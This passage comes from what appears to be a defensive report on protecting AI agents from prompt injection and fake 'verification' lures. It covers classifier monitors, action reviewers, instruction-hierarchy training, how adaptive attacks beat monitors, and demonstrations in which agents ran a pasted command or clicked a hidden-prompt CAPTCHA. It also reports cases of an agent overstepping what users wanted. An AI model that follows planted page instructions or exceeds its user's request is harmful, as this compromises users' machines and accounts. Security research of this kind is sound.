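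A quick first check either allows or flags each action. To save time, only flagged actions get a second, more careful review. In Anthropic's tests, the two checks together wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions. They missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data and 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. The 17% is only about nine cases, so the true rate could easily be half or nearly twice that.

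In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but mistook something the user had said for permission. It might make the same mistake with a lure, for example by treating "do whatever the site needs" as permission to install malware.

Auto mode still did far better than the human testers, blocking 89% of the commands from the experiment compared with their 13.6%. It stopped 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers stopped six that it would have allowed. Its performance also didn't decline as sessions got longer.

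Anthropic found a smaller gap in real use. Among sessions its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, though, and some may prefer manual approval for riskier work.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety organization, gave the classifier a harder test by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. Part of the improvement was on attacks Anthropic had never seen, which suggests that the classifier had not just memorized Apollo's examples.

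Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection with 72 scenarios, each run ten times. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but the same models with no permission checks had an average attack success rate of only 0.09%, so the reviewer had almost nothing to stop. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol better show what automatic review can add. Its attack success rate fell from 19.03% with full access to 5.83% with Auto-review, OpenAI's equivalent of auto mode. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published these results, so the current rate may differ.

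OpenAI's internal tests of unintended behavior during computer use show a similar pattern, according to Tenten. Auto-review reduced the rate from 22.0% to 4.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 2.4% to 1.8% for the newer GPT-6 Astra. Astra without auto-review had a lower rate than Sol with it.

Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. It concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backward for anyone who checks every action carefully, though judging by its experiment, few people do so for long.

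## Screening what an agent reads and does

A confirmation gate relies on a person to notice that something is wrong. An injection classifier instead uses a separate model to inspect what the agent reads or is about to do and flag likely prompt injection. The reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode is one example. Repeated prompts don't wear down a classifier's accuracy the way they wear down a person's attention. Classifiers do well in many of their makers' tests, but they have done much worse against attacks that researchers designed to beat them.

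### Incoming pages and outgoing actions

A classifier can examine a web page or screenshot before the agent acts on it, or it can compare the agent's proposed action with what the user asked for. To stop a verification lure, the first check has to identify the page as a trick, while the second only has to detect that the action doesn't match the request, such as installing a program when the user wanted a price list.

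Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, a guide for developers who let Claude operate a desktop, describes classifiers that look for likely prompt injections. They scan the screenshot or other result that the developer's software sends Claude after each step. A flag steers Claude to check whether the instruction came from the user before acting on it, but doesn't stop the agent. In an earlier version of the guide, a flag made Claude ask the user for confirmation. Developers can have the protection turned off, for example if their agents run with nobody watching.

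The newer response interrupts people less, but it leaves the decision to the model that the lure is meant to deceive. A verification lure should fail the check, since the user never asked Claude to run a command. But Claude might mistake the lure for a routine step, like dismissing a cookie notice, and continue despite the warning.

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes how Google reviews an agent's actions in Chrome. A planning model reads web pages and proposes the agent's next action. Before Chrome carries it out, a separate model called the User Alignment Critic checks whether the action serves the user's goal. The critic receives only metadata about the proposed action, so text on a web page can't reach it directly. If the critic rejects the action, the planning model receives feedback and makes a new plan. After repeated failures, the planning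 model can return control to the user.

This isolation may improve the critic's judgments, even though it leaves the critic with less information. Anthropic reports that when it built auto mode, giving the reviewer the agent's explanations and the material the agent had read made it worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's wishes. A version that received only the agent's actions missed the fewest of these, but it also blocked things that users had plainly requested, so Anthropic kept the user's messages in.

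Chrome also has a page classifier that runs alongside the planning model. Parker describes its target as content intended to make the model act against the user's goal. A lure written for people might not fit that description, but Chrome also scans pages for ordinary scams.

The table compares these systems with the monitor that OpenAI built for Operator.

| Classifier | What it receives | What it judges | What happens on a flag |
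|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's computer-use screening | Screenshots and other tool results | Whether they contain a likely prompt injection | Claude checks whether the instruction came from the user |
| OpenAI's Operator monitor | The current screenshot | Whether it looks like a prompt injection | Operator pauses, and the user decides whether to resume |
| Chrome's page classifier | Each page the agent visits | Whether the content targets the model | Chrome prevents actions based on that content |
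| Chrome's User Alignment Critic | Metadata about the proposed action | Whether the action serves the user's goal | The planning model tries again or returns control to the user |
| Reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode | The user's messages and the agent's actions | Whether the action is safe and authorized | Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer approach |

### Giving the reviewer the whole command

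Action review works best when the command is part of the proposed action. An agent with a direct shell tool writes its command out in full, so the reviewer can read it. Anthropic instructs auto mode's reviewer to judge an action by its real effect, so if the agent writes a program to a file and then runs it, the reviewer has to consider what the program does.

An agent that operates a desktop is harder to review because, when it pastes a command into a terminal, the action it proposes may be only a keyboard shortcut, while the command is on the clipboard. A developer who adds action review to such an agent should therefore show the reviewer the clipboard's contents before every paste into a terminal or anywhere else that runs commands.

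Claude can propose several desktop actions at once, such as a click, some typing and a screenshot. Anthropic tells developers who require human confirmation to check before each action, because a batch can complete a multistep action in a single turn. The same advice makes sense for an automated reviewer, since a scan of the screenshot at the end of the batch could come after a pasted command had already run.

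In a browser, the action reviewer has little evidence of an attack, because clicking a fake verification box looks the same as clicking a real one and both appear to serve the user's goal. The click itself usually only copies text. The reviewer is much more likely to catch the attack at the next step, if the agent has terminal access and proposes to use it.

### Recall, precision and false alarms

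AI researchers usually call a classifier's detection rate its recall. Its precision is the share of its flags that are real attacks. As with endpoint detection, precision can be very low when attacks are rare, even if the classifier seldom flags anything harmless.

In January 2025, OpenAI tested Operator's monitor on 77 prompt injection attempts from its red-teaming sessions, in which testers play the attacker. The monitor flagged all but one, for a recall of 99%. It also flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens from normal use, a false-positive rate of 0.34%.

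OpenAI gives the monitor's precision as 90%. That can't describe the two sets of screens together, since 76 real flags and 46 false ones would make the precision 62%. OpenAI presumably calculated it on a smaller number of harmless screens. In any case, neither percentage would apply in ordinary use, where attacks are much rarer than in a test. Here is what the monitor would do with one million screens if its recall and false-positive rate stayed the same:

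| Screens that contain an attack | Attacks flagged | Harmless screens flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9,870 | 3,323 | 75% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99 | 3,356 | 2.9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 3,357 | 0.03% |

For the user, the false-positive rate matters most. A task that takes 50 screens would have about a 15% chance of at least one unnecessary pause if false alarms are independent. They probably cluster on certain websites, so most people would see fewer and a few would see them often. A pause is a minor interruption if someone is watching, but an unattended agent may sit idle for hours.

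Auto mode's two checks illustrate the tradeoff between misses and false alarms. The quick first check alone missed 6.6% of the cases in which Claude had overstepped, compared with 17% for both checks together. But it also wrongly blocked 8.5% of real actions, about 20 times as many as both checks together.

That drawback is too great for a programmer whose agent runs commands all day. It could be acceptable for an office agent that rarely needs a terminal, especially if the stricter setting applied only to commands.

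Developers can also update a classifier faster than they can retrain the agent's main model. After one red-teaming session turned up new attacks, OpenAI raised its monitor's recall from 79% to 99% in a day. The 99% seems to describe attacks OpenAI already knew about, so 79% may be the better guide to attacks it had not yet seen. When OpenAI moved Operator to its o3 model in May 2025, it kept the same monitor, which it called the primary layer of defense. In OpenAI's test of the new model without the monitor, 20% of prompt injections worked.

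### What classifiers add to the model's own resistance

The attack success rate measures how often attacks work. Recall measures only how many the classifier catches, and the model may ignore an attack that the classifier misses. Anthropic has published the attack success rate with and without its classifiers, which it calls probes when they scan incoming content.

| Test | Model | Without classifiers | With classifiers |
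|---|---|---|---|
| Browser, November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Browser, 2026, stronger attacks | Claude Opus 4.5, with the November 2025 probes | 17.6% | 16.7% |
| Browser, 2026, stronger attacks | Claude Opus 5, with newer probes and an action reviewer | 3.8% | 0% |
| Computer use, September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Coding, September 2026, stronger attacker | Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 12.80% |

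The November 2025 results come from an automated attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each test environment. Each rate is based on roughly 2,200 to 3,200 attempts. Anthropic said at the time that even a 1% success rate was a meaningful risk.

Those safeguards were far less effective against new attacks. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports a later test using attacks written by professional red-teamers. The classifiers had earlier prevented more than 80% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded against Opus 4.5, but in this test they prevented about 5%. The two tests differ in other ways, including how Anthropic graded the results and whether the model reasoned before acting. Still, the most likely explanation is that the classifiers had learned to recognize the techniques in the older test and not the newer ones.

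Opus 5 did much better by itself, and no attack succeeded with both kinds of classifier in place. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the remaining attacks the probes stopped and how many the action reviewer stopped. With both layers, 0.3% of attacks against Fable 5 still succeeded, all in scenarios that Anthropic rated low severity.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 has newer results from an automated attacker called Shade. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, trains Shade to improve its attacks on a set of scenarios and gives it 200 attempts at each.

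The computer-use test is the closest to a verification lure, because the model works from the screen. Shade succeeded twice in 2,800 attempts on Fable 5.1, with or without the probes, so the probes had almost nothing to stop. Their effect varied on other models. They cut Shade's success rate from 2.50% to 1.93% on Fable 5, and from 4.86% to 1.04% on Claude Sonnet 5 when it acted without reasoning first.

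Much of the recent progress in securing computer use seems to come from the models themselves. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that in a similar test of Claude Opus 4.6, the breach rate within 200 attempts reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. These percentages match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14. The September test also had 14 scenarios, and Shade broke Fable 5.1 in only two of them. The attackers may not have been equally strong, but the difference between the models is much larger than the difference the safeguards made.

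The probes helped much more in the coding test, reducing the number of successful attacks on Fable 5.1 by more than three quarters. But Shade still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios, compared with 38 when the probes were off. The probes make each attempt less likely to work but do little to stop an attacker who can keep trying. The rates are also high partly because Anthropic's safeguards route some cybersecurity-related requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. Without the probes, all the successful attacks came from that model's responses.

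Anthropic describes these tests as deliberately permissive, because real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they are attacking, and repeated attempts increase their risk of detection. This argument is good for an attack on one company's private agent but weaker for a lure on a public website, because attackers can subscribe to the same agent, practice in private and publish the lure only when it works.

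Other companies have released less. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, attacks hidden in material the agent processes succeeded 2.94% to 3.77% of the time against the three GPT-5.6 models in OpenAI's August 2026 tests. These tests differ too much from Anthropic's to show whose agents are safer. Parker gives no success rate for the User Alignment Critic, though he says Google continuously tests Chrome's defenses with automated attacks and pays up to $20,000 for reports of serious breaches. Google Cloud later wrote that the critic vetoes a hijacked action instantly, but this describes what the critic should do, and a measurement of how often it does so would be more useful.

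### Attacks designed to beat the defense

Published defenses often perform much worse in later tests than in the papers that introduce them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 defenses against prompt injection and related attacks. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. When the researchers used adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defense, most of the defenses failed more than 90% of the time. The researchers included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

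Some of the attacks came from software that proposed an attack, observed the result and tried again with a better version. Others came from more than 500 people in an online competition. On a subset of the tests, the software succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded every time.

Four of the defenses were classifiers that screen text going into or out of a model. The software beat three of them, including Google's Model Armor, more than 90% of the time. It beat the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. Adding more classifiers did not solve the problem.

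A defense called MELON is closer to action review. It reruns the agent on the same material with an unrelated task in place of the user's request. If the agent proposes the same action, the material probably caused it, so MELON raises a flag. Attacks designed without regard to MELON succeeded 76% of the time, and those designed with full knowledge of it succeeded 95%.

Many of the texts that got past the classifiers were not obviously harmful and contained no open attempt to override the user, so a classifier strict enough to flag them would also flag a lot of ordinary text. Nasr and colleagues also describe a common technique in which the attacker presents their task as something the agent must do before it can finish the user's, as in a verification lure.

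The study shows that a near-zero rate on a fixed set of known attacks is weak evidence of safety, but it doesn't show that the newest classifiers would fail as badly as the ones tested. The software received the classifiers' confidence scores, which an attacker might not have in practice. Most of the classifiers were small models, and the agents they protected were much easier to fool than today's.

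No attack succeeded against Opus 5 in auto mode in the test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. In August 2026, Johann Rehberger published an attack that succeeded against it in three of five runs, and two variants that worked in three of five and four of five, according to *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*. With so few runs, the true rate for the main attack could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Even the low end is far from zero, so the commissioned result evidently doesn't extend to attacks outside the test's 72 scenarios. Each step of Rehberger's attack was reasonable by itself, which makes the attack hard to catch for a reviewer that considers one action at a time.

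Defenders mostly accept the criticism. Anthropic cites Nasr and colleagues to explain why it no longer relies on fixed tests. OpenAI calls prompt injection an open challenge and aims to make attacks more difficult and costly. Nasr and colleagues consider classifiers useful against unsophisticated attacks, as one part of a broader defense.

Anthropic's main reply is that an attack has to get past both the probes and the action reviewer. If each layer missed 10% of attacks and their failures were unrelated, only 1% would get past both. More would get through if the same quality, such as looking like routine work, helped an attack past both layers. The layers may be fairly independent against verification lures, because a lure can make a page look routine but can't easily make downloading and running a stranger's program look like part of finding a price list.

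### Why general scores may not apply to verification lures

None of the results above includes a separate figure for verification lures. Anthropic came closest in November 2025, when it listed deceptive interface elements among the things its browser classifiers detect, but it gave no detection rate for them. A classifier's overall score may not apply to these lures, for several reasons.

A classifier trained to find instructions to an AI system may find none on a lure page, and the malicious command is often on the clipboard but not in the screenshot. A classifier that flagged every human-verification box would also be wrong nearly every time, because real ones are so common.

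A classifier built for verification lures could avoid much of this, because a page that combines a human check with instructions to open a system tool and paste something into it is almost certainly malicious. It might catch most of these lures with very few false alarms. Agent software could also check copied text for dangerous commands, as Chrome does for people. Lures that pose as installation guides would remain hard to detect, since genuine guides also ask people to paste commands.

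Action review looks more promising for most tasks because it doesn't depend on the lure's disguise. It loses much of this advantage when the user has asked the agent to install something, because running a downloaded program is then part of the task. The reviewer has to determine whether the program comes from the right place, and it may not be able to do so if it never receives the web page. Anthropic acknowledges a version of this problem in auto mode, where the reviewer can't always distinguish details the agent looked up from details it made up. A developer could partly address the problem with a fixed rule that compares the download address with the publisher's known addresses, without showing the reviewer any text from the page.

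## Training an agent to give web content no authority

Besides screening an agent with classifiers, developers can train its model to resist prompt injection. They usually do this by teaching it an instruction hierarchy, which ranks sources of instructions and gives web content no authority to override the developer or the user. This training has made models much harder to hijack, but it is less suited to verification lures, because a lure presents its command as part of what the user asked for.

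### The original instruction hierarchy

The idea comes from OpenAI's *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), which compared the models of the time to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. The paper ranks the developer's instructions first, followed by the user's, the model's own earlier outputs, and finally the results of tools, including web pages.

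The researchers call a lower-ranked instruction aligned if it shares the goals and rules of the higher-ranked ones, and misaligned if it opposes them or is unrelated to them. The model should follow aligned instructions and ignore misaligned ones. If it can't proceed while ignoring the misaligned ones, it should refuse.

The researchers used separate training examples for aligned and misaligned instructions. For aligned instructions, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts and placed the parts at different levels of the ranking. The model learned to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For misaligned instructions, it learned to give the answer it would have given without the planted instruction. A second model wrote the instructions planted in web search results and earned a reward whenever it confused the model under attack.

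The researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on these examples and compared it with a version not trained on them. Robustness improved by up to 63% on the main tests and by up to 34% on kinds of attack left out of training. The trained model followed harmless lower-ranked instructions almost as well as before on most tests, but it did worse on two sets of harmless requests designed to resemble attacks.

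The training data treated every instruction on a website as misaligned, a simplification that the researchers planned to refine later. Yet the paper's example of an aligned instruction is a link inviting the reader to click for a basketball score that the user wants. A model that learned perfectly to ignore website instructions would ignore cookie notices as well as verification lures.

### OpenAI's 2026 training data

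OpenAI's current ranking has four levels: its own system messages, the developer, the user and tools. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state exactly how a model should combine them. It starts with every possible response and goes through the sources from the highest rank to the lowest, updating the set of acceptable responses each time:

B(i) = B(i−1) ∩ C(i) if the two sets overlap, and B(i) = B(i−1) if they don't

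Here B(i−1) is the set of responses still acceptable after applying the instructions of the higher-ranked sources, and C(i) is the set that would satisfy the next source. Suppose a developer forbids the model to reveal a PIN. If the user asks for an answer in Spanish, the model answers in Spanish because some responses satisfy both the developer and the user. It ignores a request for the PIN because no response satisfies both.

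The training tasks are simple, such as keeping a PIN secret or avoiding a certain word, so that a short program can check the response. An attacker model writes a message that conflicts with a higher-ranked instruction, tries it on the model in training and revises it after seeing the result. The model in training earns a reward if its response still satisfies the higher-ranked instruction. Some tasks contain harmless requests that look forbidden, such as a request for a password that the developer has said is not confidential, and the model fails if it refuses them.

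The table shows what this did to GPT-5 Mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average robustness across 16 tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Tasks on which human attackers succeeded | 36.2% | 11.7% |
| Attacks resisted in OpenAI's internal prompt injection test | 44% | 100% |
| Score on harmless requests like those in the training | 79% | 100% |
| Score on harmless requests from another test, TensorTrust | 91% | 90% |
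| Chat answers preferred to those of an older model, o1 | 71% | 66% |

The training made the model only slightly more likely to refuse requests, but somewhat worse at conversation. Refusals would have increased much more without the tasks that penalize them. When Guo and colleagues left those tasks out, average robustness rose slightly, to 95.7%, but the score for handling harmless requests fell from 95.0% to 83.1%.

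The perfect score on prompt injection was measured on a fixed set of attacks. When the researchers trained a new attacker against the finished model, the attacker's success rate kept rising. Human attackers, who could also revise their attempts, needed more tries than before but still succeeded on about one task in nine.

### Training against automated attackers

In late 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both described training browser agents on simulated attacks. Anthropic plants injections in simulated web content and rewards Claude for recognizing and refusing them. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes using reinforcement learning to train an attacker against the company's browser agent. The attacker could try an attack in a simulator and read the agent's reasoning before settling on it. OpenAI then trained the agent on the attacks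 that worked and released the new version to all Atlas users. It published no success rates. By November 2026, *PIPETTE* (2026) had described this combination of automated attacks and training as common practice in industry.

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's largest effort of this kind, which trained an attacker, also called GPT-Red, together with several defending models. In each round, the attacker can change one part of what a defender reads, such as an email or a region of a web page. It earns a reward if the defender carries out the attacker's goal, which might be to leak data or run untrusted code. The defender earns a reward for ignoring the attack and completing the original task, so it gains nothing by refusing everything. OpenAI used about as much computing power on GPT-Red as on the same stage of training for its recent production models,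 and then used the resulting attacks to train GPT-5.6.

GPT-Red's attacks on the older GPT-5.1 succeeded in 84% of the scenarios from a public competition, compared with 13% for human attackers. In a similar exercise, GPT-Red's success rate against GPT-5.6 was below 4%.

OpenAI's public announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), highlights a much lower failure rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.05%, on GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. These arrive in a message from the model's user or developer, so the figure doesn't cover indirect attacks, such as those placed in web pages.

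A harder test better shows how GPT-5.6 handles new attacks. The researchers trained it on the weaker half of GPT-Red's attacks and held back the stronger half, along with some entire datasets and all coding agents. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each held-back group, and 89% in the best one. Grading errors account for some of the failures, but a strong attack of an unfamiliar kind evidently still has a fair chance of succeeding.

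OpenAI also says that the training did not affect GPT-5.6's normal capabilities or make it refuse legitimate requests by default. The announcement includes no figures for either claim, so any side effects are hard to compare with those of IH-Challenge.

Training against GPT-Red may also give an agent little practice in giving up on a task, which some verification lures require. GPT-Red usually controls only part of what the defender reads. When it replaces an image in a search result, for example, the new image must still contain the facts the user needs. The defender can therefore learn to finish the task by ignoring the suspicious part. An attacker who writes a lure controls the whole page, and there may be no article behind the "check", in which case the agent has to give up.

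Researchers are also changing the tasks used in training. *AdvSim2Real* (2026) trains a web agent inside a simulated web where both the tasks and the attacks adapt to the agent. Such a simulation could include pages where the best outcome is for the agent to stop and tell the user.

### Preference training and SecAlign

*SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024), from researchers at Berkeley and Meta, describes a cheaper method that works on models anyone can download. The model is trained on pairs of answers, one good and one bad. Suppose a user asks for an omelette recipe, and someone has planted a question about the origins of yoga in the accompanying data. The good answer gives the recipe, and the bad one responds to the planted question. Earlier methods taught the model only to produce the good answer, whereas SecAlign also teaches it to avoid the bad one.

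In the original tests, handwritten attacks never succeeded, software-optimized attacks in most cases succeeded less than 10% of the time, and the models seemed about as useful as before.

The results were different for agents. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov et al., 2025) applied SecAlign to a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, and compared it with an improved version.

| Measure | No defense | SecAlign | Meta-SecAlign |
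|---|---|---|---|
| Office and other tool tasks completed, no attack | 59.8% | 6.2% | 84.5% |
| Web tasks completed, no attack | 62.2% | 45.9% | 59.5% |
| Attack success rate on the tool tasks, fixed attacks | 14.7% | 0% | 1.9% |
| Attack success rate on a simpler test, optimized attacks | 98.1% | 53.8% | 47.1% |

In training, SecAlign always placed the planted instruction at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whatever came last, even the user's own request, and often produced no output. Its perfect score against attacks on the tool tasks is therefore much less impressive, because an agent that does nothing is unlikely to carry out a planted instruction.

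Meta-SecAlign varies the position of the planted instruction and uses the model's own answers as training examples. The jump to 84.5% occurred only in Llama 3.3 70B, which had been failing many of these tasks for other reasons. Three other models' scores on the tasks fell by one or two percentage points.

The last row of the table was an early sign of trouble. According to Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, newer adaptive attacks beat Meta-SecAlign more than 95% of the time. They blame weak training attacks and a flaw in the training formula. For each example, SecAlign and Meta-SecAlign minimize

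loss = −log σ(β × (log T − log R))

where T is the trained model's odds of giving the good answer over the bad one, R is the same odds for a reference model, β controls how close the trained model stays to the reference, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The reference is the original, undefended model reading the same attack.

Suppose that model prefers the bad answer by 9 to 1, so R is 1/9. If training raises T to 9, the odds have improved 81-fold. The loss is then already fairly low, so further training changes the model less, although it may still give the bad answer one time in ten. SecPO calculates R from the original model's response to the same request without the attack. Those odds might be 1,000 to 1 in favor of the good answer, so the loss is still high when T is 9, and training continues to raise T.

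SecPO also trains on stronger attacks, each the best of 240 attempts. With 800 attempts per task, attackers succeeded on 8.8% of the tool tasks against SecPO and 78.8% against Meta-SecAlign on the same base model. The researchers found no noticeable loss of usefulness on nine tests without attacks.

These large improvements may not carry over to verification lures. Chen and colleagues' definition of prompt injection excludes cases where the agent should follow instructions in the data because they fit the user's request, and a verification lure is designed to look like one of those cases.

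### A "check" before the article loads

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize an article. The page shows only a notice that the article will load after the visitor completes a check by copying and running a command. The page contains no instruction to disregard the user, and the user did ask for the article.

The page ranks last in the hierarchy, so it can't change the task or lift a developer's ban on using the terminal. If the page contained a request for the user's files, the agent would have no reason to send them.

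Under the formula in IH-Challenge, the model ignores a web page's instructions only if no response can satisfy both the page and the sources above it. If a user asks for a summary of a page that tells the agent to run a command, the agent can satisfy both by running the command and then writing the summary. Read literally, the formula therefore requires the agent to run the command. OpenAI surely doesn't intend this, since Guo and colleagues also describe tool results as untrusted, but the formula tests only for conflict between instructions.

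The user also has an unstated wish not to install malware, and this wish outranks the page, but the agent can detect the conflict only if it already suspects that the command is malware. The agent therefore has to work out what the command does, and ranking the user above the page can't help with that.

The notice contains both an instruction and a claim about how the website works. An agent can refuse to follow instructions from a web page and still run the command because it believes the claim.

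The same page could ask for several things that all seem to fit the user's request:

| Step the page asks for | Likely harm if the page is lying | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Close a cookie notice | Little | Do it |
| Tick a box to prove the visitor is human | Little from the click alone, but a lure may copy a command | Follow the developer's rule, which may be to stop |
| Enter the user's password | Someone takes over the account | Ask the user, and check the site's address |
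| Run a command | Someone takes over the computer | Decline, and tell the user what the page asked for |

The page has the same rank in every row, so the rows differ in the possible harm and in whether the task would normally need the step. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) builds severity into training, but it treats a violation as more severe when the model breaks a higher-ranked instruction. That measure wouldn't distinguish a cookie notice from a command on the same page.

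Reading an article never requires a terminal command, so a well-trained agent should decline to run one. It could look for the article elsewhere, or report that it stopped because the page contained instructions to run a program. If the agent has somehow misjudged the page, the user loses only a summary.

The closest published example comes from the GPT-Red paper. A user asked an agent to build a small web program from a starter project. When the agent ran the project's checks, it saw a planted message that a required preparation step was missing. Adding the step would have meant downloading and running a stranger's code. GPT-5.5 added it, while GPT-5.6 ran the checks another way. GPT-5.6's result is promising because the message presented the code as a required step, as a lure would. However, this is only one example, and GPT-5.6 had another way to finish.

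Developers can make the problem easier by adding a rule, such as never running a command from a web page unless the user has asked the agent to install or run something. A page that tells the agent to run a command then directly contradicts the developer, and under the instruction hierarchy the agent should ignore the page. Hierarchy training makes the model more likely to follow the rule even when a page offers a plausible reason for an exception. The rule does not protect a user who has asked for an installation if the agent lands on a fake guide.

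### Whether training can be enough

The laboratories acknowledge that prompt injection remains unsolved. In July 2026, Wallace and colleagues wrote that "robustness remains far from solved" while presenting OpenAI's most robust model to date. The current version of the Meta-SecAlign paper, revised in 2026, says much the same about its own method. In November 2025, Anthropic called prompt injection "far from a solved problem", and a month later OpenAI said it was unlikely ever to be fully solved. The disagreement is about how much training could eventually help.

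OpenAI is optimistic about this approach and describes GPT-Red as the start of a self-reinforcing cycle, in which each new model makes a stronger attacker and the attacker makes the next model more robust. In *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), OpenAI says it expects a maximally intelligent model to resist social engineering better than a person would, but that using one won't always be feasible or cost-effective.

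The same article makes a good case for limits outside the model. A company trains its customer service staff to spot dishonest refund claims, but it also caps the refunds they can give because it expects some staff to be fooled. OpenAI applies the same reasoning to agents by looking for a source, through which an attacker can influence the agent, and a sink, an ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. For a verification lure, the source is the page and the sink is the terminal. A developer can remove the agent's access to the terminal.

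Training can only lower the rate at which agents fall for lures, and even a low rate may not be enough when they encounter many lures. Suppose a company's agents encounter 1,000 lures in a year and each lure has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one infection is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%. Training that made the agents fail a tenth as often would reduce this to about 10%, which many companies would still consider too high.

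Failures are probably not independent, however. Every copy of an agent runs the same model, so a lure that works on one copy may work on most of them. If so, the average failure rate understates the damage that one well-tested lure could do. OpenAI compares prompt injection to scams against people, which nobody has fully solved either, but The Decoder calls the comparison misleading. Scams differ in at least one important way, because people vary in what they fall for.

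In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated and advised organizations to focus on reducing its impact, according to Tech Digest.

Extra safeguards don't always add much to a well-trained model, though. Guo and colleagues tried several, such as repeating the higher-ranked instruction or having a second model rewrite the response. Against fixed attacks, most of them helped the original GPT-5 Mini, but they did little for the trained version's robustness and sometimes reduced it. Against human attackers who could adapt, a second model that monitored the responses cut the attack success rate from 11.7% to 7.1%. These safeguards rely on a model's judgment, so the results are only weak evidence about fixed limits such as removing the terminal.

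Fixed limits give a firm guarantee only for what they cover, and only if someone has set them up correctly. An agent that reads articles can work almost as well without a terminal, and removing it means the agent's susceptibility to these lures hardly matters. An agent that installs software needs both a terminal and internet access. Restricting it to a list of approved download sites would help, but would also block legitimate programs from sites missing from the list. The more unfamiliar software such an agent has to handle, the more its safety depends on the model's judgment, and therefore on good training.

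## Testing an agent against verification lures

When an agent's safety depends on its judgment, the people who deploy it need to know how often that judgment fails. No published figure seems to exist for how often a current agent runs a command from a verification lure, so organizations that want a figure for their own agent will have to measure it. Two demonstrations from 2025 show that fake verification checks can fool agents, and larger studies have measured related mistakes, such as clicking on fake dialogs and paying fraudulent shops.

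### Rehberger's demonstration

At a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, Johann Rehberger showed an agent falling for a ClickFix page. According to *AI ClickFix*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, the agent ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the page closely resembled those that criminals use on people. The agent clicked a button, which copied a command to the clipboard. It then followed the page's instructions to open a terminal, paste the command and run it. The command downloaded a script and ran that too.

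Rehberger says that Claude rarely refused, and that refusals almost disappeared after he made small changes to the page. He tried a few versions of the attack, and nearly all of them worked. In one, the agent read the command from the page and typed it into the terminal without using the clipboard.

He doesn't say how many times he ran the demonstration, so we can't calculate a success rate. "Rarely" could mean one refusal in five attempts or one in fifty. Evoke Security (2025) wrote that he had tested the attack's effectiveness, which makes the demonstration sound more like a measurement than it was. His title refers to hijacking computer-use agents in general, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the only model he names. Still, one success shows that an agent can go from a lure page to running a command.

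Anthropic has released several generations of Claude since then. Nobody appears to have published a retest of Rehberger's page on a newer model, so the demonstration is weak evidence about today's agents.

### PromptFix

Three months later, Guardio's *Scamlexity* described a fake check aimed at Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. Guardio sells protection against online scams. In the scenario, a user receives a message that seems to come from their doctor, with a link to test results, and asks Comet to deal with it. The link leads to a fake CAPTCHA. The page also contains a message to the AI, invisible to people, that it may complete this particular check for the user. Comet clicked the button, which downloaded a harmless file.

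Guardio calls this attack PromptFix and describes it as ClickFix for the AI era, but Comet never copied a command, opened a terminal or ran anything. Security software could still have checked the file as it arrived. PromptFix also relies on hidden text addressed to an AI system, which many injection classifiers are designed to detect. The test shows that a fake check can get an agent to click when it should have handed control back to the user. We don't know whether Comet would have gone on to run a command.

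Some coverage blurred what the tests showed. The headline of Hackread's *AI Browsers Can Be Tricked Into Paying Fake Stores in PromptFix Attack* attributes to PromptFix the result of a separate test, in which Guardio asked Comet to buy a watch from a fake Walmart site. Comet sometimes paid, but other times refused or asked the user to complete the purchase. Infosecurity Magazine's *"PromptFix" Attacks Could Supercharge Agentic AI Threats* separates the tests and mentions that the file was harmless. But it introduces PromptFix as a new version of a technique for making people paste and run scripts, so readers could easily assume that the agent ran one. The Hacker News (2025) describes PromptFix more exactly, as a prompt injection inside a fake CAPTCHA.

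### Clicks on fake pop-ups

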